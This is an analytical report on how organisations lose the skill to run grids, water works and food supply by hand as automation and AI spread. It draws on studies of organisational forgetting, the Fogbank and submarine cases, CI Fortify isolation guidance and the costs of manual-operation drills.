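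The 5% is close to some real figures. The US Department of Energy reported in 2017 that about a quarter of electricity and gas utility employees would be ready to retire within five years. If all of them left in that time, the loss would be 5.6% a year, but people often keep working after they could retire. For water, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employers would have to replace 8.2% of treatment operators each year between 2016 and 2026, including those who moved to other occupations. Without replacements, half of the skilled staff would be gone in 12 years at 5.6% a year and in 8 years at 8.2%. Utilities do replace most of the staff who leave, but it is unknown how many of the new staff learn to work by hand.

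The formula is too optimistic in some respects. It multiplies by the share of workable sites, which implies that extra people can make up for missing equipment. But a company with local controls at 70% of its substations can operate at most those 70% by hand, however many people it has. The formula also gives everyone the same chance of leaving, although the people who learned the work before automation are the oldest. If the youngest of them is 45 and they all retire by 65, none will be left in 20 years, but the formula would still give 36%.

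Records and spare parts don't appear in the formula, but they affect the size of the minimum crew. A crew without an up-to-date wiring diagram takes longer at each site, so the company needs more crews. Paper records can save much of that time, as Norsk Hydro's printed order book did.

### How much do organisations forget?

Economists have measured a related loss in factories. A factory usually needs fewer hours of labour per unit as it makes more of a product, and a common rule of thumb is that the hours fall by 20% each time total output doubles. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace total output with a stock of experience that can shrink:

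experience this month = λ × experience last month + units made this month

λ is the share of its experience that a factory keeps from one month to the next. A λ of 1 means no loss, while a λ of 0.96 means the factory loses 4% each month and has to make it up through new production.

American shipyards built thousands of Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War, and researchers often use them to study how production knowledge is lost. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that this knowledge fades rapidly. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, which took more labour to build after production slowed in the 1970s, and estimated the loss at about 4% a month. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined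 the ships using records from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of loss, which "may well be zero".

The table shows what these rates would mean for a factory that stopped for a year. The monthly figures for Argote and the upper figure for Thompson come from the physicist César Hidalgo, as quoted by kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6%, which is hard to reconcile with Thompson's own summary, so the table starts Thompson's range at zero.

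| Study | Product | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year | Labour needed per unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 15 to 25% | 3 to 14% | 1.9 to 3 times |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 4% | 61% | 1.2 times |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 0 to 6% | 48 to 100% | 1 to 1.3 times |

The last column, which uses the 20% rule, is the one that matters for manual fallback, because a job that takes three times the labour needs three times the crew. In the grid company's formula, that equals keeping a third of the skill. On Benkard's or Thompson's figures, the company would still have about 80% or more of its skill after a year. Even at the highest rate of loss, the factory could make the product, but it would need more labour.

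Much of the disagreement probably comes from other things that changed in the yards and factories at the same time. Thompson could allow for changes in the mix of ships. A yard's hours go up when it switches to an unfamiliar type, which may look like forgetting to anyone who counts only ships. He had already found in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) that estimates of learning in the yards changed once he counted investment in equipment, and that some of the gains came at the expense of quality. If new machinery explained part of the improvement, the workers had less knowledge to forget.

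Aircraft production has a similar problem. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They found that parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished aircraft accounted for much of the extra cost that others had put down to forgetting. Supervisors and managers filled in for production workers during strikes, and costs rose slightly around each strike but soon returned to normal. The researchers had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011 and used a substitute, so their case against Benkard's study of that aircraft is weaker than their case about McDonnell Douglas's own aircraft.

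The strikes were also short, and the people who understood production never left. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used records of individual paramedics on every trauma-related ambulance run in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to separate the effect of staff leaving from that of fading skill. Ambulance companies did lose proficiency, and staff turnover contributed twice as much to the loss as the decay of individual skill.

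That ratio may not hold for utilities. Ambulance companies lose staff quickly, and David and Brachet point out that skill has less time to fade when people don't stay long. An engineer who watches a control system for 30 years has much longer to get rusty, so decay would probably account for more than a third of the loss at a power company. David and Brachet's result still supports giving departures and training a lot of weight in any estimate.

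### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American and British submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, and production of the warhead ended in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, decided to make more Fogbank to extend the life of the W76.

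By then it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Only a small pilot facility remained of the production plant. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing plant for 30 years, so it also had little construction experience. The contractor underestimated the work needed before the plant could start, and argued with the agency over which safety rules applied.

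The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. A crash programme called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the Texas assembly plant ready and its technicians' skills current.

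The batches of Fogbank were too pure. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites an article in a Los Alamos journal, which explains that the original process had left an impurity that the warhead needed. Staff had rebuilt the process from historical records and had to change it to put the impurity back. Better record-keeping in the 1980s might not have helped, because the original staff couldn't have recorded a requirement they didn't know about.

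The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if designers stopped working and trained nobody, nuclear weapons would to some extent have to be invented again. Their argument concerned *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing a job alongside others and can't fully put into words. The American weapon designers they interviewed described relying heavily on judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries with detailed information about other people's bombs still had to do much of the development again. The first Soviet test came in 1949, although Soviet spies had obtained the American plutonium design by 1945. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain's first test came more than five years after its 1947 decision to build a bomb.

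Those dates are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries spent much of that time building reactors and producing plutonium. Good records also preserve a lot of know-how. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says its staff still use detailed production records from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that stopped making plutonium parts for warheads in 1989.

People also disagree about whether Fogbank is an example of lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, read the audit as evidence of bad management, and much in the audit supports that. The agency had planned to practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute early, but it practised too little and put off the substitute until 2007. It had seen no need for a substitute because it had made Fogbank before, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against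 assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

The NNSA would not have needed a risky plan if it had kept making Fogbank. It allowed two years to relearn the work in the new plant. The plant opened around March 2006, and the recertified process and first warhead followed in 2008, so the estimate was about right. Including construction and preparation, it took eight years to get from the decision to the product. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said that retirements had made the job harder, but that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

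### Submarines and sextants

Britain nearly stopped building nuclear submarines, though it never stopped operating them. The last of its Vanguard-class boats entered service in 1999, and the first of the next class, Astute, in 2010. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow fell from over 13,000 around 1990 to about 3,000 in the early 2000s. Engineers from the American submarine builder Electric Boat had to help with the Astute programme from 2003. By 2009 it was 57 months late and 53% over budget, with a forecast cost of £3.9 billion for the first three boats.

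The research organisation RAND reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence and found that both industry and the ministry had greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. The gap can't explain the whole overrun. According to *Learning from Experience*, a history of the programme by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, the ministry also changed how it bought submarines, and the yard was using new design software.

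American submarine builders had a much shorter gap. U.S. Naval Institute (2012) notes that they could draw on recent experience from a class that the navy had cut from 29 submarines to three, which was enough to keep designers and welders at work. The same article warns that countries start new designs less often now that submarines last longer, and that skills in design, construction, testing and management fade unless someone deliberately maintains them. A water utility that replaces its treatment plant every 50 years has the same problem.

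The US Navy recovered a much simpler skill within a few years. Navigators can work out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars with a sextant and using tables. The US Naval Academy began to cut back this training in the late 1990s and stopped it in about 2006, because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It resumed the training in 2015, partly because of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The first students got only a few hours of instruction, which must have cost little.

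The navy still had sextants, and publishers still printed the tables for celestial navigation. International rules require merchant officers to learn the method, so the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. The navy had stopped teaching it for a short enough time that many serving officers had learned it as students. But a few hours of training teaches someone how to take a position, and probably not how to take an accurate one from a rolling deck after a week without sleep.

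### Estimates for the grid, water and food

The ranges below are estimates based on the capacity formula and the American leaving rates. Nobody has measured how many skilled people there are for each one needed, or how much of their skill they keep, so those values are assumptions. The optimistic cases assume that employers fully train replacements for half of the leavers, and the pessimistic cases assume that they train none. The share of sites workable by hand is set at 95%, or 90% in the pessimistic case for water.

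| Ability | Pessimistic assumptions | Optimistic assumptions | Estimated time until it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a grid for several days without its control computers | 1.5 skilled people for each one needed, 70% of skill kept | 2.5 skilled people, 80% kept | 0 to 20 years |
| Running water works by hand for several weeks | 2 skilled people for each one needed, 80% kept | 3 skilled people, 90% kept | 5 to 20 years |
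| Supplying a reduced range of food without ordering and stock software | Warehouses rebuilt without manual access every 20 years | Every 40 years | 10 to 20 years |

The range for grids starts at zero because most of the eight companies in FERC's 2017 study had never practised a restoration without SCADA, the grid's control computers. The ability to restart a grid with those computers working should last longer, since control-room operators must train for it every year.

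Manual skills have better prospects in water systems because staff at places like Minot still read gauges by hand as part of the job, so newcomers learn some of the work anyway. Individual places can differ widely from the national figure, though. A town with two operators can lose the ability to run its system by hand when one retires, while a large city may have enough skilled people for decades.

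Food wholesalers have already lost the ability to handle their normal range on paper, as United Natural Foods and Asahi found. Handling a smaller range mostly takes people to pick goods and drive lorries, and new staff can learn to pick goods in days, so equipment matters more than skill. The aisles in an automated warehouse may be too narrow or too high for people to work in. If companies rebuild a twentieth of their warehouses that way each year, half will be unusable by hand in ten years. The estimate uses that as the point of loss, although half the usual volume of food might still be enough for some time.

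### What would make the loss sudden?

The formula gives a smooth decline, but several of its terms could drop together. One refurbishment project can remove the hand switches from every pumping station in a city. A generous redundancy offer can empty a department of the people nearest to retirement, who know the most about manual work. If a utility hired heavily in one decade, those workers will also retire within a few years of each other.

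A company that uses an AI system to run its control room might stop hiring trainees, cut existing staff and remove the old panels in the same budget year. A decline that would have taken ten years could then take one or two. The losses described here all came from factory shutdowns, staff turnover and conventional technology, so there is no record yet of how often companies would do this with AI.

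A decline can also go unnoticed for years and then look sudden. The NNSA believed in 2000 that it could make Fogbank, and only found out in 2007 that its batches were unusable. A utility that never runs a full manual drill could fall below the minimum crew it needs for manual operation and not discover this until the next failure.

In a national failure, some organisations would also find that they had been counting on the same people. If 100 towns each plan to call the same 20 retired operators, each plan is reasonable for a local failure, but in a national one most of the towns would get nobody.

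## What do governments now ask operators to be able to do by hand?

National governments are better placed than individual towns to notice that many operators are counting on the same emergency help. Since October 2025, several governments have asked operators to prepare for a crisis that affects many of them at once, through a programme called CI Fortify ("CI" stands for critical infrastructure). The programme deals mostly with isolating control systems, and operators work by hand where disconnecting those systems breaks something.

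### From three months to "weeks to months"

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (October 2025) asks operators to be able to isolate their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services going, and to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. Critical services are those that people need to survive, or that support national security and the economy.

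The centre's main worry is that hackers working for foreign states get into infrastructure networks in peacetime so they can sabotage them in a conflict.

Colonial Pipeline's shutdown in 2021 shows why operators need to prepare for isolation. Hackers broke into the company's office computers, and the company stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution. The US East Coast was short of fuel for a week.

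CISA launched a US version on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for "weeks to months", and to assume that telephone companies, internet providers and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the control network. CISA also tells them to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says this means drills and discussion exercises as well as written plans.

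The US and Australian agencies then published detailed joint instructions on 28 July 2026, the same month attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems.

### What an operator has to do

The procedure that CISA and ASD's ACSC set out in July begins with a list of the fewest systems that can deliver the service. At a water works that draws from a river, the list would include the pumps, filters, chemical dosing and their controllers, but not billing or the software that schedules pumping for when electricity is cheap.

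The operator then identifies critical customers, such as hospitals, military bases and other utilities, and sets a service target, for example in megawatts or gallons a day. A water plant that normally supplies 10 million gallons a day might set a target of 6 million. If two of its three treatment lines can produce that much, the operator removes the third line and its controllers from the list.

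This kind of target suits some services better than others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that energy and transport companies can choose to serve one customer before another, but water systems can't. A hospital gets its water through the same pipes as the streets around it, so the utility has to maintain pressure across the whole district or send tankers.

Next, staff map every connection between the vital systems and anything else, recording who owns it, what information it carries and how long the operator can do without it. Some of the most troublesome connections are to ordinary office services, which are easily overlooked because they don't seem part of the plant. If the server that checks passwords is on the office network, operators may be unable to log in to their control screens once they disconnect from it. Control systems may also get the time from an outside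 source. Without it, a typical computer clock drifts by about a second a day, so after three months two devices could disagree by a minute or more, which makes it hard to work out which alarm came first.

To remove these dependencies, operators must give vital systems their own switches, routers and servers, along with their own backups, login service and clock. Many utilities can't separate everything, because they reach distant pumping stations or substations through a telephone company's network. The agencies accept encrypted links in that case, but tell operators to treat the telephone company's network as hostile. If that network fails, encryption doesn't help, and staff would have to drive to the sites, as they did in Plymouth.

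The agencies advise operators to disconnect in stages. In their example, an imaginary electricity transmission company first stops staff from reaching the control systems from home, then from elsewhere in its own buildings. Next it cuts all links between control systems and office systems, then the less important links to other control systems, and finally everything else. Each stage makes an attack harder but also disrupts more of the company's ordinary work, so managers should decide beforehand which events would trigger each one.

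The agencies want operators to test the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss a dependency. Suppose two treatment plants each have a backup connection to the other's login server. Each plant passes a test on its own because the other is still connected. If the utility isolates both in an emergency, neither can use the other's server, and both may fail. Operators should also keep the isolation plan on paper.

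### Where the manual work comes in

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that isolating a network will break business processes, and that people will probably have to handle manually whatever used to pass automatically between it and connected networks. The table gives typical examples.

| Connection that the operator cuts | What stops | What people do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access for staff and suppliers | Engineers can't examine faults from home or from the manufacturer's office | Travel to the site and work from manuals |
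| Link to a grid control centre or another utility | Readings and instructions no longer pass automatically | Telephone the readings and write down the instructions |
| Office network | Meter data, stock levels and repair orders | Copy them on paper or carry them on a memory stick |
| Cloud software, including some AI tools | Forecasts and early warnings of faults | Use local software or their own estimates |
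| Rented links to distant sites | The control room's view of those sites | Send people to read the gauges |

Small tasks can use up a lot of staff over three months. If a company has to phone 100 readings to its grid operator every hour, and each takes 20 seconds, the calls fill 33 minutes of every hour. The company then needs somebody on duty day and night, which takes four people working ordinary weeks.

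Memory sticks can also carry malicious software into the isolated network. Operators usually scan them on a separate computer, but that computer may not be getting updates either.

All of this manual work happens at the edge of the system. The programmable controllers and SCADA screens inside the isolated network keep running, so an operator could pass an isolation test without anyone touching a hand switch. The agencies also want operators to build more capability into the isolated network. This benefits the service and reduces the manual work, but it gives staff no practice in running the plant without its controls.

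Operators would have to run the plant by hand if attackers had already damaged the controllers, or had left malicious code in them that activated after isolation. Staff would then have to rebuild the systems from offline copies of the software and settings. ASD's ACSC notes that the minimum service during a rebuild may involve manual processes, but does not say how many staff this would take or how long they should be able to sustain it. The Arkansas City water works, the only one known to have spent months rebuilding, had to borrow operators from other towns. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect that operators would compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and specialists in a national crisis.

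### The principles on AI

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025), nine agencies from seven countries warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI or the wider system fails. They add that staff may miss something important because the AI missed it. They also expect AI-enabled attacks on control systems to increase as more AI systems come into use.

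The agencies mostly recommend ways to check the AI. They say staff should learn to compare its output with other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear, and should know what to do if the output is wrong. The agencies also want clear written procedures and AI systems that explain their decisions. They say training should maintain operational competence, but they don't suggest how often staff should run the equipment by hand or how to test them.

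The agencies advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved in the decision. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where an AI system does control equipment, problems can get worse before anyone notices, so the agencies recommend safety limits at which a person has to step in.

The agencies say that keeping people in the decision helps maintain their training, but this is the weakest part of their case. An operator who approves a coagulant dose recommended by software is not practising the jar test. Kluge's experiment with the simulated plant suggests that this kind of routine contact does little to prepare people to take over. Operators would probably keep more of their skill if they worked out their own answer before seeing the AI's, but the agencies don't ask for that.

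The advice on failure is more concrete. Operators should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and set thresholds for switching, such as the AI's accuracy falling below a set level. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They should also negotiate with suppliers for the right to switch off AI features, and ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. A utility that got these terms into its contracts would find isolation much easier.

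None of it is binding. The document states that every action under it is voluntary.

### Laws, money and exercises

The United States has funded some work on simpler backups, an idea that came partly from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the attack could have been worse, and Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. Senators first introduced a bill on the subject in 2016, and it became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of the annual defence act.

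The law required the Energy Department to run a two-year pilot with volunteer energy companies. The pilot was to look for new kinds of weakness and evaluate ways to protect the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. An analogue control, such as a float that closes a valve when a tank is full, has no software for a hacker to change. Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The law gave no agency new power to make rules.

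The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists what came of it:

- a national strategy for designing energy systems with cyberattacks in mind
- a searchable list of more than 75 security standards
- a model network design for electricity companies
- 20 categories of weakness in control systems

These are useful to engineers, but none is an analogue or manual backup, or an evaluation of one. In December 2025, six years after the law passed, the department's web page still listed the final report as "coming soon".

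The EU's AI Act goes further because it is binding. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. Companies that use it must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

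The oversight duty covers the decision to stop the AI system, but it does not require anyone to be able to run the water works afterwards. That may not matter if conventional automation takes over. If the utility has removed that automation, a trained overseer can halt the plant but cannot keep the water flowing.

North America's largest grid security exercise, GridEx, is voluntary. NERC's information-sharing centre has run it every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Utilities and government agencies practise responding to a simulated wave of cyber and physical attacks, without touching the live grid. The exercise can reveal that two companies are relying on the same repair crew, or that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether a crew could run a real substation by hand for a week.

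### How far practice has followed

CISA has begun to assess how well individual operators could work in isolation. Andersen said in May that the first few assessments had started as a pilot but declined to name the operators, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*. No operator seems to have published results from a full isolation test, let alone one lasting three months. The best earlier evidence is FERC's 2017 study, which found that most of the eight grid companies it covered had never practised a restoration without SCADA.

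CISA may also struggle to assess many more. Its regional offices, which are due to do much of the work, have lost staff through layoffs, retirements and forced moves, though the administration has approved 329 new posts across the agency. Alger (2026) reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency will cut back services that support infrastructure.

Operators have said little in public about the obstacles they face. The Australian centre expects trouble with network design, business processes and staffing, and an American academic has objected that operators will not pay for what CISA wants. Crowell & Moring mention that some recovery procedures need a licensing server, a computer that confirms the customer has paid for the software. Transelec similarly depended on a supplier when its backup SCADA would not start during Chile's blackout. Much of the public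 support for CI Fortify comes from security suppliers whose products would help operators comply.

Voluntary advice can still matter. Crowell & Moring, which sells advice on the subject, expects regulators, insurers and courts to ask whether the operator had followed it after a failure. Some governments also have binding cyber security rules. New York adopted rules for water and sewage systems in March 2026, with $2.5 million in grants for smaller utilities.

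Most rules on manual work require equipment or training rather than a test of whether operators can do the work by hand. Wisconsin requires some unattended water plants to have manual controls, and the North American grid rules require hours of restoration training. Airline licence checks come closest to testing manual ability because an examiner watches the pilot fly, but pilots in Ebbatson's study who had just passed a check still varied a good deal in how well they flew by hand.

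A water works might directly measure its ability to run by hand by timing how long an ordinary night shift takes to reach the plant's emergency service target with the SCADA system and controllers switched off, and how long the shift can hold that level. CI Fortify already asks operators to set the target, but not to find out whether the night shift could meet it by hand.

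## What would it cost to keep the ability?

A utility that wants its night shift to be able to run the plant by hand has to pay for standby equipment, staff and practice time. It also loses efficiency while people practise and runs the risk that a drill causes a failure. Some of these costs have market prices, but the others depend on assumptions about wages and crew sizes, so any national total built from them is rough.

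### What grids already pay for standby equipment

Black start has the clearest price, because grid operators pay some power stations to provide it. In PJM's part of the eastern United States, these payments came to $74 million in 2024 and $51 million in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The 2025 figure was about $0.06 for each megawatt-hour (MWh), or 0.1% of the total cost of wholesale power. A household that used 10 MWh in the year paid about 60 cents. Two generating units at one power station, Chalk Point, received $171 million in 2025 in top-up payments, which go to generators when market prices don't cover their costs.

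Such a low price may not keep enough plants offering black start. In April 2025, PJM asked the federal regulator to let it revise the payment formula, including the part that covers the capital cost of meeting cyber security standards. PJM explained in its *Response to Deficiency Letter* (2025) that it wanted to keep "adequate incentives" for plants to continue providing the service.

Britain pays more. NESO forecast that restoration services would cost £6.2 million a month from August 2026 to January 2027, or about £74 million a year at that rate. Its forecasts vary widely, with an earlier one at £10.2 million a month and another at £2.2 million. This may be partly because NESO has sometimes helped pay to build equipment, which makes spending uneven.

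Britain pays for restoration services through its balancing charges, which are spread over about 262 million MWh a year, according to NESO's *Final BSUoS Tariffs for 2026/27* (2025). A restoration cost of £74 million comes to about 28p per MWh, roughly six times PJM's price, but it is only a little over 2% of the £3,093 million Britain spent on balancing its grid in 2025–26, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). Britain probably needs more restoration capability than PJM for each unit of demand, because it has a legal deadline for restoring power and no alternating-current links to its neighbours.

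The British figure also leaves out some costs. Generators without a restoration contract still have to meet some restoration requirements, and they can claim the expense back. The original estimate for these claims was £85 million. Nobody had claimed anything by the end of 2025, but NESO expects to charge customers £48 million for these claims in 2027–28.

These payments fund generators that can start without power from the grid, but not crews to staff substations and communicate by telephone. Water works and food wholesalers receive no equivalent payments.

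### Full staffing or a drilled reserve

A post staffed round the clock needs 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 4.2 people, or about five with leave and training. If each paid hour costs the employer $80, including benefits, trainers and overheads, one person's 2,080 paid hours a year cost $166,400, and the five people needed for the post cost $832,000.

The alternative is a *drilled reserve* of people who have other jobs and practise manual operation for perhaps 40 hours a year. At $80 an hour, each person costs $3,200 a year, so five cost $16,000. Full staffing costs 52 times as much because people in the reserve spend only one week a year on manual work.

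| Who is covered | Full staffing, per year | Drilled reserve, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One post, 5 people | $832,000 | $16,000 |
| A grid company with 100 substations, 500 people | $83 million | $1.6 million |
| 10,000 field operators | $1.66 billion | $32 million |
| US community water systems, 212,000 people | $35 billion | $680 million |

The grid company would need 400 fully practised people to keep one person at each of its 100 substations for months. The table lists 500 because people who practise for one week a year will be rusty, and 500 people at 80% of full skill can do the work of 400.

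Forty hours a year is far more than American rules require. Grid field staff must train for two hours every two years, which would cost about $800,000 a year for 10,000 people. Splitting the 40 hours into two sessions six months apart would add some travel but no wages. It would probably preserve more skill, because after roughly six months people have lost about half the accuracy they gained from training.

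A reserve has two weaknesses that don't show in its price. Its members may be at home when the failure starts, and no reserve could have reached Richmond in time to close its filter valves. A failure that fast requires people already on site or a valve that closes by itself. Members also leave their ordinary jobs when the utility calls them up, which matters most if those jobs include repairing the grid.

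### Scaling up to a country's water works

Most of the 152,000 public water systems in the United States serve places such as campsites and schools that have their own wells. About 50,000 are community systems, which supply homes all year. Roughly 4,000 of these are large and supply about four-fifths of the people.

Suppose a large water system needs 30 extra people to run by hand, enough to fill four posts for workers driving between pumping stations and two at the treatment plant. A small system needs two people, since one person can fill a water tower in a day shift. Across 4,000 large systems and 46,000 small ones, the total is 212,000 people. Running drills for all of them would cost about $680 million a year, or $2 per American. Employing them all for manual work would cost more than $100 per American.

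The full-staffing figure is too high for small towns, many of which already employ their two people. The reserve would be hard to fill because the country has only about 125,000 water and wastewater treatment operators. Utilities would also have to train pipe crews, meter readers and office staff, who would be new to the work and need a first course much longer than 40 hours.

None of the utilities in the cases so far has published the full cost of running by hand. Arkansas City comes closest, but its figure of $163,751 leaves out overtime. Staffing one extra post day and night for the 87 days at $80 an hour would have cost $167,000, so labour may well have doubled the bill.

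### Practice during ordinary work

Practice is cheapest when it is part of the job. Hand-flying an approach in good weather costs an airline almost nothing extra. For simulator practice, suppose the simulator and instructor cost $600 an hour, two pilots share them, and each pilot is paid $150 an hour. An hour of practice then costs $450 per pilot, and four extra hours a year for each of 5,000 pilots would cost an airline $9 million. Ordinary flights can't replace all of this simulator time, because pilots can practise stalls and engine failures safely only in a simulator.

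Running systems by hand also gives up some of what automation saves. Washington's Metrorail expected automatic driving to save about $7 million a year. If drivers took one trip in ten by hand, the railway might lose a tenth of that saving, or somewhat more because a slow train delays the ones behind it. It could limit the loss by practising at quiet times.

The timing of practice matters even more for an AI system. American power companies reported saving $20 million with AI dispatch. If that is a yearly figure, switching off the tool for an eight-hour drill would cost about $18,000 on an average day. Switching off a forecasting tool worth up to $100,000 an hour could cost up to $800,000 over eight hours. A sensible company would drill on a mild day, although its staff are most likely to need the skill when conditions are bad.

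A drill could also cause a failure. Richmond estimated the cost of its 2025 water crisis at $5 million. If one drill in 1,000 caused a failure that expensive, the expected cost would be $5,000 a drill, which is small next to the $96,000 a year it costs to drill 30 people. If one in 50 did, the expected cost would be $100,000 a drill, more than the wages. A water works can reduce the risk by running one treatment line by hand while the others stay automatic, and by keeping the protective cut-outs working.

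### What a long failure costs

The best evidence on what a national blackout costs comes from Chile. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) used the Chilean central bank's records of nearly all card payments to compare spending around the blackout of 25 February 2025 with the same days in earlier years. Spending fell by 34.7% that day. Over the next four days people made up about half of that, which left a net loss of 17.8% of a day's spending. Tax records of retail sales, which include cash, gave a similar result.

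How much sales recovered depended on what people were buying. Car sales fell by 60% and then recovered by 52%, since people can put off buying a car for a couple of days. Supermarket sales fell by 25% and recovered by less than 10%.

Measured by card payments, the blackout cost $36 million after counting the recovery, or $70 million without it. Customers went without about 32.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so the cost per missing megawatt-hour (MWh), which economists call the *value of lost load*, was between $1,118 and $2,170. Gonzales and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because card payments leave out most lost production, as well as danger and inconvenience. A survey for Chile's energy commission put the value for businesses at about $6,430 per MWh in interruptions of four hours or more, and a method based on economic output gave more than $14,000. At those values, the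 same blackout would have cost between $200 million and $450 million.

Applying the Chilean values to Spain and Portugal gives a very rough cost for the Iberian blackout. The two countries lost 31.5 GW of demand, and about half took ten hours or more to return. If demand came back steadily, customers went without roughly 300 GWh. That loss comes to about $340 million to $650 million using the card-payment values, $1.9 billion using the survey value and $4.2 billion using the output value. Both countries are richer than Chile, so the low end is probably too low.

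Manual skill could only have shortened the two blackouts, not prevented them, so the benefit of drills is the value of the hours saved. Gonzales and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of a day's electricity lost cut a district's spending that day by about 1.9%. They used differences in outage length that came from distance to the original fault and from how long nearby power stations took to restart. When they compared districts directly, they found almost no link between electricity lost and the fall in spending, but that comparison is misleading if operators restored the most valuable districts first.

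An extra hour without power is about 4% of a day, so it would cut that day's card spending by about 8%. Chileans spend around $200 million a day by card, so the hour would cost about $16 million in lost sales, or $8 million if half of those sales are made later. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third as large to more than one and a half times as large. The dispute over whether Transelec's loss of SCADA delayed the recovery involves sums of this size. Testing the backup generator that failed to start would have cost very little by comparison.

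### How likely must a failure be?

Drills are worth their cost if

yearly chance of the failure × loss that drills avoid > yearly cost of drills

The example here is a grid the size of Spain's and Portugal's combined, with 10,000 field operators, or four for each of 2,500 substations. Running drills for them costs $32 million a year, while employing the same number full time costs $1.66 billion. The table compares two failures. In the first, a blackout lasts about a day, and drilled crews shorten it enough to save a quarter of the lost electricity. In the second, the control computers are down for a week, and manual work maintains half the normal supply instead of none.

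| Failure | Value per MWh | Loss avoided | Yearly chance at which drills pay | Yearly chance at which full staffing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, a quarter of the loss avoided | $1,118 | $84 million | 38% | Never |
| One day, a quarter of the loss avoided | $6,430 | $480 million | 7% | Never |
| One week, half of supply kept | $1,118 | $2.7 billion | 1.2% | 61% |
| One week, half of supply kept | $6,430 | $15.8 billion | 0.2% | 11% |

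Whether the ability is worth its cost depends almost entirely on how likely a long failure is. If a government expects only blackouts like those of 2025, the drills are hard to justify on these figures unless such blackouts come every few years. If it thinks an attacker could disable the control systems for a week once in a century, the drills roughly break even at the lowest value and return five times their cost at the higher one. Full staffing is poor value in every row unless a week-long failure is more likely than almost anyone would assume.

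Nobody can estimate that yearly chance from the historical record. None of the blackouts in Chile, Iberia or Ukraine lasted close to a week, and a hostile state's decision to attack isn't a random event like a storm.

The table also overstates the benefit of drills, because it credits them with all of the electricity kept on by hand, and undrilled staff would keep some of it on. If drills accounted for only a tenth of the difference, the yearly chance of a week-long failure would need to be ten times higher to justify them, at 12% and 2%. However, the table may undervalue long outages, because its value for a missing MWh comes from card payments during an outage that lasted hours. Economists usually assume that this value falls as an outage goes on, but after a week without water pumps or heating people would be dying, which card payments don't measure.

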